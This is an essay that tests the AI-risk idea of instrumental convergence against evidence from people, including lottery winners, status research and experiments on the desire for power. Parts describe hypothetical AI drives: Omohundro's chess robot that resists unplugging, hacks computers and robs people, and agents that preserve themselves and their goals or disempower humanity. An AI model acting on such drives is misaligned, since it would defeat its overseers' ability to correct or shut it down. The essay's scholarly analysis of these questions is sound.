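# Instrumental convergence in humans, firms, states and evolved organisms

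## What the thesis claims and how existing agents can test it

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents who want very different things will seek some of the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. A smuggler and a bishop may share no final goal, but both can use money and reliable information. The idea comes from people who worry about artificial agents, and most of the writing on it concerns machines far more capable than any in use. But people, firms, public agencies, states and organisms have left records of what they pursued, so we can check how well the idea describes them.

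The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard statement of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claims that certain means would make an agent more likely to succeed, across a wide range of goals and circumstances, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five. The first two are self-preservation and goal-content integrity, because an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists and still has that goal. The third is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. The fourth is technological perfection, because better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values. The fifth is resource acquisition, because nearly every project takes materials, energy or time.

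Later writers added power to the list by name. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) suggests that many if not all of the usual items are ways of gaining power, if power means the ability to influence what happens. This is broader than power over other people. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends order a pizza, and each will go along with whatever toppings anyone else proposes. Each friend then has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's.

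Bostrom qualifies each of his five means with an example from human life. People often seem to value survival for itself, so their efforts to stay alive are not purely instrumental. They let their values drift and sometimes change them on purpose. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake later, though they don't yet. A person with good advisers may have little need to know things herself. The handloom weavers may have had sound instrumental reasons to oppose mechanized looms, which threatened their livelihood. People gather resources far beyond their biological needs, and Bostrom attributes much of this to the pursuit of status, mates, friends and influence, though he argues that an agent without rivals could have other reasons to accumulate resources. In each case, whether the means is worth pursuing depends on the agent and its situation.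 *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) goes further on goal preservation, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, on whose earlier papers Bostrom drew, had already applied the idea beyond machines. *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides from his company, Self-Aware Systems, lists drives that any rational system would have and describes them as applying equally to humans, corporations, animals and political groups. Omohundro repeated the point in a 2012 book chapter, *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, but limited it to rational animals, humans, corporations and political groups with simplistic goals. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It resists being unplugged, breaks into other computers for their processing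 power and robs people at cash machines, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Most humans, he wrote, have a much richer set of goals, including compassion, and live in societies that watch for antisocial behaviour and punish it.

That condition matters a lot when testing the idea on existing agents, because few people have one simplistic goal, and it is an open question how many institutions do. Omohundro's claim predicts that people and firms will behave more like the chess robot the narrower their goals are and the less anyone holds them back. It does not by itself predict that ordinary people or firms will behave like the robot.

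### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's statement moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these and adds a claim about degree, which gives three claims:

- The usefulness claim (Thorstad's "Goal Realization"): certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
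- The pursuit claim ("Goal Pursuit"): a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- The catastrophic pursuit claim ("Catastrophic Goal Pursuit"): they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Many later authors, Thorstad observes, define the thesis as the usefulness claim and then assume or argue that pursuit follows from it.

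The usefulness claim is the easiest to establish because it concerns only goals and means, so one can defend it without knowing anything about the agents who have the goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning still needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. But it is hard to deny that money, health and information are useful for most human purposes.

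The pursuit claim needs more, because it is about what agents do, and an agent usually has several goals at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, since he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Whether pursuing a means makes sense also depends on the odds of success, how bad failure would be and what else the agent could do with its effort. The agent must also notice that the means would help, which Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to do more often. And the whole argument assumes that the agent has goals and acts to achieve them. Thorstad sets aside doubts about this assumption, but they are serious for a corporation and more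 so for a tree.

Establishing the pursuit claim would not settle how much of the means agents will seek. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, as do most people with jobs. Very few people seek control over all of humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail. Evidence that nearly everyone wants some money therefore supports the pursuit claim but gives almost no support to the catastrophic claim, which requires evidence about people or institutions that have a chance to gain far more than they already have.

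Gallow and Tarsney use decision theory to ask what an agent with random desires would choose, and both arrive at weaker versions of the thesis. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires or give it more choices later, but no bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent goal in a limited sense, but that we often can't rank two options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He expects the result to predict relatively little in a world of many rivals like ours.

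### An illustration with ten periods

A small, invented numerical example shows how a means can be useful to almost any agent and still have a limit.

An agent with ten periods spends the first k building capacity, such as tools, savings or training, and the remaining 10 − k working on its final goal. If it builds no capacity, it produces one unit per working period, and each period of building raises that rate by one unit. Its total output is (10 − k)(1 + k).

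| Periods spent building (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total output | 10 | 18 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 10 | 0 |

The formula is the same whether the units are chess games, sermons or barrels of oil. An agent that wants as many units as possible does best with k = 4 or 5, which yields 30 units, three times what it would get by starting work at once. So agents with very different goals have reason to build capacity first, and the usefulness claim holds for all of them. But none has reason to build for a sixth period, because it would lose more output from the shorter working time than it would gain from the extra capacity. This is satiation, the point beyond which more of a means is not worth what the agent gives up to get it.

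If the goal is complete at 10 units, the agent can reach it without building anything (k = 0). An agent in a hurry might still build, since two periods of building would let it finish in less than five and a half periods instead of ten. If the goal is one unit as soon as possible, building only causes delay. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Time spent hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery.

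The limits in the example come from its assumptions that building takes up working time and that the agent can tell when it has finished. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and for which acquiring more resources has no relevant downside. It could keep acquiring them to recount the paperclips, because each count makes it slightly more certain that there are 32. A longer horizon also raises the limit in the example, where the best k rises to 49 or 50 with a hundred periods instead of ten. An agent can therefore find a means useful and still stop pursuing it at some point, but that point depends on what the agent gives up to pursue it, what its goal is and how far ahead it looks.

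### How different agents come to behave alike

If many different agents do turn out to seek the same means, what one can conclude depends on how they came to seek them.

Convergence by reasoning happens when each agent works out that the same means serves its own goal. Bostrom's everyday example is filing a tax return. People with all sorts of aims file one because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of those aims, though one would not normally say they have a drive to file.

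Selection can produce convergence without any such calculation. Suppose one restaurant owner on a street wants to get rich and another wants to keep her grandmother's recipes alive. Restaurants that waste food run out of money and close. Ten years later, every kitchen left on the street could be careful with its stock, even if no owner had ever connected thrift with her own aims. Omohundro describes a biological version, in which an organism that behaves irrationally gives others an opening to exploit, so natural selection makes later generations more rational. He notes that insects with entirely pre-programmed responses are expert at avoiding predators. Selection also distorts the evidence, because a survey of existing agents covers only those that have lasted so far. It will tend to overstate how common the survivors' habits were among all the agents that ever started out.

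Convergence by built-in motive happens when evolution, upbringing or training makes agents want the means for its own sake. A hungry person eats without considering how starvation would affect her other goals. Bostrom's observation about human survival fits this category, and some of the human desire for status may too.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same behaviour. Natural selection presumably did much to make people afraid of death, and a person who fears death can also reason that she needs to stay alive to bring up her children. But the explanations lead to different predictions. Bostrom's argument is about reasoning, and if reasoning explains the behaviour, we should expect it in any agent that can reason about means and ends, whatever its history. Selection gives reason to expect it only in agents that face similar competition, and a built-in motive only in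 agents formed in a similar way. A built-in motive is also the weakest support for the thesis, because an agent that wants resources for their own sake is pursuing a final goal rather than an instrumental one.

### What to ask of each case

Bostrom's thesis is about "many" agents and a "wide range" of goals, so a single case, such as a hermit or a tycoon, can't settle it. The relevant questions are how commonly people, firms, agencies, states and organisms pursue instrumental goals, why they do so and how far they go.

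Similar behaviour among agents supports the thesis only if their final goals differ, because shared goals would also explain the similarity. People are a doubtful sample because, as Bostrom points out, human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster among all possible minds, in which the political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Institutions may vary more, at least in their official aims, but those aims may have little to do with what their members actually work for.

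One way to check whether agents pursue a means because it serves their goals is to see what happens when it stops helping. Someone who saves to buy a house will probably save less after buying it, whereas someone who loves money for itself will keep saving as before. If the behaviour continues after it stops being useful, a built-in motive or a habit left over from past selection is the more likely explanation. The check is not decisive, because people also save for goals they have not told anyone about.

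An agent may stop acquiring resources or power because it has enough, because going further would damage something else it cares about, or because others are in its way. These reasons can look the same from outside. But if the agent became stronger or its rivals weaker, restraint that depends on obstruction would end, while restraint that comes from satiation or a conflicting goal might well continue. Omohundro thought that even human sociopaths usually follow social norms because of monitoring and punishment, which would mean that some human moderation depends on obstruction. The most informative cases are therefore those in which an agent could have taken much more with little sacrifice or risk, and the record shows whether it did.

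## Money and social status as means to many ends

Money is the easiest of the proposed means to test, because nearly every adult in a modern economy has to decide how hard to work for it, and lotteries give large sums to ticket buyers at random. Status is harder to measure, and nobody can give it to everyone at once. People pursue both, often seeking one to gain the other.

### Why money suits almost any purpose

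Economics textbooks list three functions of money: people use it to pay for things, to compare what things are worth and to store value for later. Because people accept money as payment, a baker who wants a haircut doesn't have to find a barber who wants bread. Because money stores value, a farmer who sells his wheat in October can wait until spring to decide what to buy. Money is also easy to divide. Someone who owns a cow can't trade a tenth of it for shoes and keep the rest alive, but she can sell the cow and spend a tenth of the price on shoes. So a person can have good reason to earn money before she knows what she will want, when she will want it or how much it will cost.

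Money is useful only if other people accept it, and people who lack an accepted money tend to find one. In *Money as tool, money as drug*, the psychologists Lea and Webley (2006) mention prisoners of war who used cigarettes as money, generally trading them for more than they were worth to smoke. When the rouble collapsed at the end of the Soviet Union, much of the Russian economy returned to barter for lack of an alternative, while people in Central Europe used dollars and Deutschmarks, which were easier to get there. The traders presumably had many different aims, and even a prisoner who did not smoke could see why cigarettes were worth holding, so this is one of the clearest cases of people converging on the same means by reasoning.

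Money can't buy some things, partly because people object to its use. Young British adults told Webley and his colleagues that money was not a suitable present for their mothers. People often accept a book token where they would not accept cash, even though the token is also worth an exact sum. Webley and Lea also found a partial taboo on paying neighbours for their help, so someone whose final goal is to be on good terms with their neighbours may do better to lend them things than to pay them.

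The philosopher John Rawls relied on the usefulness of money and a few other things in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), four decades before Bostrom's paper. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it or what they would want from life. To choose, they would need some idea of what would be good for them. Rawls therefore assumed they would want "primary goods", which a rational person has reason to want whatever else she wants. His list of these goods was rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

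Rawls claimed that primary goods are useful, but he saw that people might not always pursue them. He allowed that some people, for religious or other reasons, might not want more of these goods, and replied that nobody would force them to accept a larger share. That reply works well for a gift but less well for a salary, because most people have to give up time to earn one. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in a 1973 review that primary goods are more useful to someone with an individual plan for a good life than to someone whose ideal depends on living in a particular kind of society. For example, a woman who wants to live in a village where nobody owns anything gets no closer to it by becoming rich. Rawls later based his list of primary goods on what free and equal citizens need, which makes it less useful as a guide to what people in general will pursue.

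### How people come to want money for itself

An agent can learn to want a means to a reward before the reward arrives. In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe published experiments in which chimpanzees learned to put poker chips into a vending machine that released grapes. The chimpanzees would then lift a weighted lever to get chips, much as they did for food, even when they had to wait before spending them. They still valued the chips for what they bought, and preferred those that worked in the machine to brass ones that bought nothing.

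The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that people could come to value money independently of its uses. In his account, which Lea and Webley summarize, an object that regularly accompanies a reward becomes somewhat rewarding itself. If it accompanies many different rewards, its appeal no longer depends on a person lacking any particular one. Someone who has just eaten has no use for another meal, but money has also accompanied warmth, drink and company, and she is likely to lack something. If Skinner was right, people should find it unusually hard to get enough of a means to many ends, because of these past associations rather than any calculation.

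Lea and Webley compare two theories of why people want money. Most strong human motives, such as hunger and sexual desire, have an obvious biological function and close counterparts in other animals. The desire for money has neither, and money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for people to have evolved an appetite for it. Tool Theory holds that people want money only because, and only so far as, they can exchange it for things they already want. Under Drug Theory, money also acts on people directly by imitating some natural reward, without delivering the benefit that made the reward worth seeking. Saccharin imitates sugar in this way, and a cardboard disk can imitate a female grayling butterfly well enough that a male will court it. Lea and Webley suggest that money appeals to human instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

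Their evidence for the drug-like part is varied. People often respond to the face value of a sum rather than to what it will buy after inflation, an error economists call money illusion. After a decade of rapid inflation, British people remembered pre-decimal coins as larger than the same coins under their decimal names. When Britain replaced the pound note with a coin in 1983, the press reacted with hostility that Lea and Webley call absurd. In one brain-imaging experiment, the offer of immediate money stimulated areas associated with immediate reward, although the money came as tokens for an online bookshop and the books would take days to arrive.

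Much of this evidence shows that people think about money oddly, not that they want it for its own sake. Money illusion could simply be bad arithmetic. The brain result is more relevant, but a brain might respond early to money only because money is a reliable sign of a reward. The best test is what people do when a currency loses its value. Lea and Webley report that people lose interest in it very quickly, which favours Tool Theory. They add that the loss of interest is rarely total, but for that they rely on anecdotes about people who keep worthless notes.

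Critics disagreed about whether the distinction between money as a tool and money as a drug helps. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) argued that it is too coarse to be of much use in understanding money. Lea and Webley had conceded that someone ingenious enough could stretch either metaphor to cover all the evidence. Ainslie (2006), in *What good are facts?*, accepted that money has an emotional value beyond the goods it can buy. Lea and Webley replied that money is both a drug and a tool.

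That seems sensible, and it means only the tool-like part of the desire for money gives Bostrom's thesis much support. We would also expect people to stop seeking money at different points depending on which part drives them.

### How much money people want

Economists often assume that people always want more than they have. To test this, Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples across six continents to imagine an "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money it would include.

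People might name a modest sum only because they dread the work or risk of getting a larger one. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that the researchers removed this reason by having people choose a prize in an imaginary lottery, with the same chance of winning whichever prize they chose. Each prize was ten times larger than the last, from $10,000 up to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Someone with any use for more money, and no objection to having it, should therefore have picked $100 billion.

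In every country, only a minority chose the top prize, ranging from 8 percent to 39 percent. In 86 percent of the countries, the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most people chose $1 million or less. These limits were not related to how rich the country was. People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries whose people more readily accept inequality and put more weight on group life. Almost 40 percent of the Indonesian sample chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20 percent in Britain.

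Bain also reports that those who wanted the $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people. Yet when they ranked their values, they put no more weight on helping others than anyone else did. This result is hard to interpret. Some may have had a large charitable project in mind, and others may have felt they ought to have a good reason for picking such an enormous sum.

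This is fairly strong evidence that most people can imagine having enough, but it does not show that they want little. Spread evenly over fifty years, without interest, $10 million is $200,000 a year, far more than most people in any of these countries will ever earn. The money was also imaginary, so people lost nothing by choosing a modest amount.

In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article from CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity, the researchers recall a more specific objection from some economists, who pointed them to work by Richard Easterlin. Easterlin and his colleagues had used a large American study, which ran from 1975 to 1991, to argue that wants are insatiable because new wants replace the old ones as people satisfy them. On this view, a person who names $10 million today would name a larger figure once she had it. In *Are people's economic wants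 insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno re-examine the American data, which cover 11,865 people, and argue that the earlier conclusion came from highly selective subsets. The objection is still reasonable against the lottery question, which asks people about a fortune they have never had.

Real lotteries get around part of this problem. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) used official earnings records to follow Swedish lottery players. People who buy many tickets may differ from people who buy few, so the researchers compared players within groups in which chance alone decided who won how much. In the monthly ticket lottery, for example, they matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets in that draw. Their sample contained about 201,000 people aged 21 to 64. Most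 had won very little, but almost 1,500 of the prizes were worth at least a million kronor, or about $140,000.

Winners worked slightly less. Their yearly earnings before tax fell almost immediately by about 1.1 percent of the prize, and the drop lasted for more than ten years. A winner of a million kronor earned about 11,000 kronor less per year, or 5.5 percent of the sample's average earnings. In the first five years, a prize of that size reduced the working week by about 1.3 hours and the share of people with a job by about two percentage points. The researchers found no sign that winners were more likely to change their occupation or employer. They estimate, using a model of how people spread work and spending over a lifetime, that winners use about 13 percent of such a windfall to replace earnings they give up and spend the rest.

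Hardly anyone quit, but that doesn't show that people never have enough. A million kronor is only about five years of average earnings in the sample, and it raised the average winner's expected lifetime resources by roughly a fifth, which leaves plenty of reason to go to work. The largest lump sum in the scratch-card lottery was 5 million kronor, or about $700,000, well short of the $10 million that satisfied most of Bain and Bongiorno's respondents, so the Swedish study did not test whether people would stop at that point. Cesarini and colleagues also tested whether larger prizes had a disproportionate effect, as one might expect if people leave work once they pass some threshold, and found no clear evidence of it.

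The results suggest that lottery winners treat earning at least partly as a means to other ends. They work less when they have more money from elsewhere, and a standard model of forward-looking people can roughly reproduce the pace at which they cut back. Winners who received monthly instalments behaved much like those who got everything at once, which also suggests planning. Winners may have kept most of their hours partly because a job provides company, routine and respect as well as pay.

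### Earning more than one can use

In both the ideal-life question and the Swedish lotteries, extra money was always useful because people could spend it, save it or give it away. It is therefore hard to tell whether someone wants more for a good reason or simply keeps accumulating it. For *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment in which the surplus was worthless.

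Each participant sat alone at a computer for two five-minute periods. In the first, they could listen to pleasant piano music or press a key that interrupted it with a short, disagreeable noise, which stood in for work. A certain number of noises earned one chocolate. In the second, they could eat the chocolates they had earned but could not earn more, and they had to leave any remaining chocolates on the table, so they could not save them for later or give them to family. According to a description of the method that Bownds (2013) quotes in the blog post *Overearning*, participants knew all this in advance and knew that their only objective was to make themselves as happy as possible.

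The "high earners" received one chocolate for every 20 noises they listened to, and the "low earners" received one for every 120. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), an article from Hsee's business school, reports that high earners collected 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while low earners collected 2.5. High earners therefore listened to just over 200 noises each and low earners to about 300, so a sixfold difference in earning rate made a much smaller difference to the amount of work. The average high earner could have earned everything they ate with about 86 noises. Hsee and his colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

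The researchers checked whether the high earners had misjudged their appetite or simply liked pressing the key. When they described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates would be satisfying, the most common answer was four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*. In another version, the researchers told some participants, once they had 12 chocolates, that they could not earn any more but could keep listening to the noise. These participants listened to fewer noises than people without a limit and rated themselves as happier.

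Another version used jokes instead of chocolates, and participants had to view all the jokes they earned within three minutes. The ideal number was about 6.6, because many more would go by too fast to read. Participants who started earning right away ended up with 11.3, while those who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier.

The last result is the most informative about why people overearn. A brief question about how many chocolates or jokes they needed brought people almost exactly to the best stopping point. It should have made little difference if they had wanted these things for their own sake, as a miser wants coins. They seem to have been following a habit of earning whenever they could, which they could drop once they noticed it. Hsee and his colleagues speculate that the habit survives from times when people gathered resources to stay alive and could hardly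 imagine having too much.

A ten-minute experiment with a computer and some sweets is weak evidence about careers, and Hsee claims only that the same thing may happen outside the laboratory. But the experiment shows a kind of accumulation that the thesis does not explain. Hsee's high earners are like an agent in the ten-period example that keeps building capacity into the seventh or eighth period. Their goal gives them no reason to do this, and they do less of it when they reason better. People who accumulate a great deal may therefore need a great deal, or they may not have considered what it is for.

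### Status, by fear or by esteem

People might also want far more wealth than they need for the social reasons Bostrom mentions. He thinks these are perhaps more common than expensive aims that are altruistic or have nothing to do with other people. On this view, much of what wealth does is raise its owner's social standing.

Status is the respect and deference that others give, and people can gain it through dominance or prestige, which Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues compared in *Two Ways to the Top* (2013). Others defer to dominant people because they fear force and intimidation, and to prestigious people out of esteem for skill and knowledge they are willing to share. A gang leader has dominance, a well-liked surgeon has prestige, and some people have both.

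The researchers asked small groups of students who did not know one another to rank pieces of equipment by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the moon. Each student made a private ranking before the group agreed on a joint one, so the researchers could measure a member's influence by how close the joint ranking came to her own. Members whom the others rated as either dominant or prestigious had more influence, but only the prestigious ones were well liked. In a second study, people who watched clips of these meetings looked more at the dominant and prestigious members than at the rest.

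Status gives a person some influence over what a group does, which would help with a wide range of goals. A campaigner who wants to save a local library and a developer who wants to demolish it both do better if the council listens to them. The claim that money is useful for many ends therefore holds about as well for status, but this leaves open whether people seek status because it is useful.

Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland took up a related question in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015). They define status more narrowly, as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which leaves out deference that rests on fear. To count as fundamental, in their view, the desire for status has to meet four conditions:

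- People's well-being and health suffer over time when they lack status.
- The desire drives a wide range of behaviour aimed at gaining or keeping it.
- The desire does not derive from some other motive.
- It appears in people of different cultures, sexes, ages and personalities.

"Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?" (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviewed a large literature and concluded that the desire for status meets four criteria for a fundamental motive: it affects well-being and health, drives a wide range of behavior, does not merely derive from another motive, and appears across cultures and different kinds of people. People keep track of their status, try to appear valuable to others, choose settings in which they will rank higher, and react strongly when someone threatens their position. The evidence on well-being is harder to interpret, because people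 with high status often have other advantages that could make them happier and healthier.

The condition that matters most for instrumental convergence is that the desire for status must not derive from other motives. If people wanted status only for the sake of influence, income or friendship, it would be an instrumental goal. Anderson and his co-authors argued in particular that the desire for status is distinct from the need to belong, since a person can feel fully accepted by a group and still mind that nobody in it listens to her. If they are right, people want status partly for its own sake, and the fact that so many people want it is evidence more about human nature than about what agents with arbitrary goals would do.

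Natural selection could plausibly have produced this desire. In *Men's Status and Reproductive Success in 33 Nonindustrial Societies* (2016), Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. They counted physical strength, hunting ability, wealth and political influence as measures of status. Higher-status men did better on outcomes such as the number of their surviving children, with an average correlation of 0.19. This modest correlation would account for less than 4 percent of the variation among men, and it is much weaker than the 0.80 they report for nonhuman primates. But natural selection can act on small advantages that last for many generations. The link was not significantly weaker among foragers than among farmers and herders, which suggests that it is older than agriculture.

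The men in these studies may have sought status without trying to have more children. Status could have become attractive because ancestors who sought it left slightly more descendants, while the descendants want to win an argument or a seat on a committee. The studies cover only men, so they can't settle how a similar desire arose in women. They also describe societies in which wealthy or influential men could often take additional wives.

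### A good that not everyone can gain

Status depends on how people compare with one another, so unlike money, it cannot increase for everyone in a group at once. Suppose a firm posts a monthly ranking of its ten salespeople. If all ten double their sales, they all earn more commission, but the ranking stays the same. Those who care only about their rank have gained nothing from the extra work, though they would have fallen in the ranking without it.

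People who seek money for the sake of rank have no natural stopping point. Someone who wants a house, a pension and a good school for her children can work out roughly what they cost, but someone who wants to be richer than her neighbours can't name a figure, because it depends on how much they have, and they may be trying to get richer than her. Each of them might be content with much less if the others stopped too. This may partly explain why those who chose the $100 billion prize in Bain and Bongiorno's survey tended to value power and success, although the survey can't show which came first.

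Two things make competition for status less intense. First, people belong to many groups, so someone with low status in one can have high status in another, as when a junior clerk is the best tenor in a choir. Second, one person can sometimes gain respect without anyone else losing it. Rawls's social bases of self-respect, for example, include equal citizenship, which everyone can have at once.

In *The Origins of Deference* (2012), Cameron Anderson, Robb Willer and colleagues used this second distinction to study why people often choose positions below the top. Across five studies, they found that the desire for respect may well be universal but that the desire for high rank varies a great deal. Many people preferred a middle or low position. Their preference depended largely on how much they thought they contributed. Those who believed they had little to offer a group assumed that the others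 expected them to take a lower place, and they went along with this.

This could be called modesty, but it also makes instrumental sense, because someone who claims more standing than the group thinks she deserves risks losing the respect she has. She does best to aim for the highest rank that others will grant without resentment, which may be rather low. It is less clear what she would do if they could not object. Her restraint depends on their expectations and might not last if those changed, whereas a lottery player who wants $1 million for an ideal life has a reason to stop there that does not depend on anyone else. Whether people want authority over others, as opposed to respect from them, is a separate question.

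### Reasoning, selection and built-in motives

Reasoning explains much of why people pursue money. People who grew up without money quickly learn to use it when they move somewhere that uses it. People also abandon a currency that stops buying things, and they work a little less after a windfall. People's final goals differ enough for this behavior to support the pursuit claim, at the moderate level at which most people pursue money.

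Selection and built-in motives explain less of why people pursue money. Evolution has not had time to produce an appetite specifically for money, and someone who neglects money today usually survives, unlike a restaurant that wastes its food. But evolution may have left people with a habit of gathering whatever they can get, which would fit the uneaten chocolates. Upbringing may also attach some people to money itself, as Drug Theory suggests. Both the habit and the attachment would lead people to accumulate more than is useful to them.

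People probably seek status mainly because of a built-in motive, which likely came from natural selection. Reasoning affects how they pursue it, including whether they bully or impress others and how high they aim. The built-in motive also weakens the support that great fortunes might seem to give the instrumental convergence thesis. A tycoon who makes a second billion to outrank someone with one billion is using money as a means. But if most tycoons want to outrank others, their similar behaviour may come from that shared goal, and it is weak evidence about agents that don't care what anyone thinks of them.

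## The desire for power over others, and why many people lack it

Power over others is the ability to decide what other people do or get. A retired judge may enjoy her neighbours' respect without wanting to decide how they live. Such power would help with many goals, because most large projects need other people's cooperation. If people generally pursue whatever is useful to them, as the pursuit claim suggests, many of them should want it.

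### Power and autonomy

Some of what looks like a desire for power is a desire to be left alone. A chef who opens her own restaurant may want to command a kitchen, or she may only want to stop working for someone else. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019) distinguishes three things a business owner has: power to determine what her employees get, control over what she gets herself, and autonomy, meaning that nobody interferes in her affairs. Someone can have autonomy without power, as a hermit does, and a sergeant has power over his squad but little autonomy.

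In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (2016), the psychologists Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker, Floor Rink and Adam Galinsky asked whether people want power to influence others or to gain autonomy. In nine studies, with participants from Europe, the United States and India, people who saw a position of power as a source of autonomy wanted power more. Seeing it as a source of influence over others did not have this effect. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not. Such studies rely largely on self-reports, and people admit more easily to wanting freedom than to wanting control over others. But if the result is right, many people would lose interest in high office once they could get the same freedom another way.

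Autonomy fits the instrumental convergence thesis well, since almost any plan goes better if nobody can veto it. It also has a natural limit, because a person can't gain more of it once nobody interferes with them.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, take another distinction from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, between politicians who want power as a means and those who want it as an end. The first kind seek office to achieve a prior aim, such as passing a law, while the second adopt whatever programme is most likely to win. Power is an instrumental goal only for the first kind, though the two may be hard to tell apart during a campaign.

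### The power motive in stories

The American psychologists David McClelland and David Winter thought that people could not reliably say how much they wanted power, so they measured it indirectly. Participants look at a few ambiguous pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to another man, and write a short story about each. Trained coders count the passages in which a character tries to affect other people, for example by threatening them, persuading them or giving help that nobody asked for. McClelland and Winter assumed that people who often think about power would write about characters who do too.

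In research for his book *The Power Motive* (1973), Winter showed some students a film of John F. Kennedy's inauguration and others a film unrelated to power. To decide which passages to count, he compared the students' stories and built the scoring system from themes that were more common after the Kennedy film.

The scores predict some behavior. Winter found that students with high scores were more likely to hold office in student organizations. McClelland and Richard Boyatzis (1982), in *Leadership Motive Pattern and Long-Term Success in Management*, studied stories that managers at the American Telephone and Telegraph Company had written when they were new to the firm. Sixteen years later, managers in non-technical jobs tended to have risen higher if their stories had shown a fairly strong concern with power, less concern with being liked and a good deal of self-restraint. The pattern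 did not predict promotion among engineers and other technical managers.

The scores poorly predict what people say about themselves. When Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss combined 49 papers in 2014, the average correlation between story measures and questionnaires about the same motives was only about 0.13, and it was lower still for power. Defenders of the method reply that stories measure what draws a person's attention, while questionnaires measure what she believes about herself. They may be right, but that leaves no agreed measure of how much someone wants power. The scores also don't show how much power would satisfy a person. Someone whose stories are full of power may want to run a department or a country, and the scoring doesn't distinguish between the two.

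### What people give up to stay in charge

Economists have tried to measure the desire for authority by making people pay for it. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012) reports experiments with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. A "principal" and an "agent" had to choose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Among the face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and the other 33 paid nothing. Each player could spend points on searching to raise the chance of learning what all the cards were worth. The principal began with the right to pick the card, but could give that right to the agent before the search.

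In two versions of the game, the principal earned 40 points from her own favourite card and 35 from the agent's. She lost little by letting the agent choose, and she gained because people search harder when they will make the decision. A principal who cared only about her expected earnings should have delegated every time. Principals delegated in 35.5 percent of cases in one version and 42.7 percent in the other. Those who delegated earned about 30 percent more than those who kept control in the first version, and about 45 percent more in the second.

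Most principals who kept control would have done better to give it up, even by their own estimates of how hard the agent would search, so misjudging the agent does not fully explain their choice. Inexperience does not fully explain it either, because in a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals still kept control in more than 40 percent of the last 25 rounds.

Fehr and colleagues think that much of this reluctance to delegate comes from a dislike of being overruled. Sometimes a principal handed over the decision, found out where her favourite card was and then saw the agent choose a different one. Principals who had this experience were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who earned the same amount without knowing what they had missed. People may also have kept control to avoid regretting that they gave it away. Neither motive requires enjoying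 power over the agent. A principal who hates being overruled is mostly defending her say over her own earnings, which is closer to a desire for autonomy than to a desire for power over others.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured in money how reluctant people are to give up control of a decision. Each principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to let the agent decide. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her. Each option was also a gamble, with known chances of known payments to both players. The researchers later showed her the two gambles without mentioning who had made any decision, and asked what certain sum she would accept in place of each.

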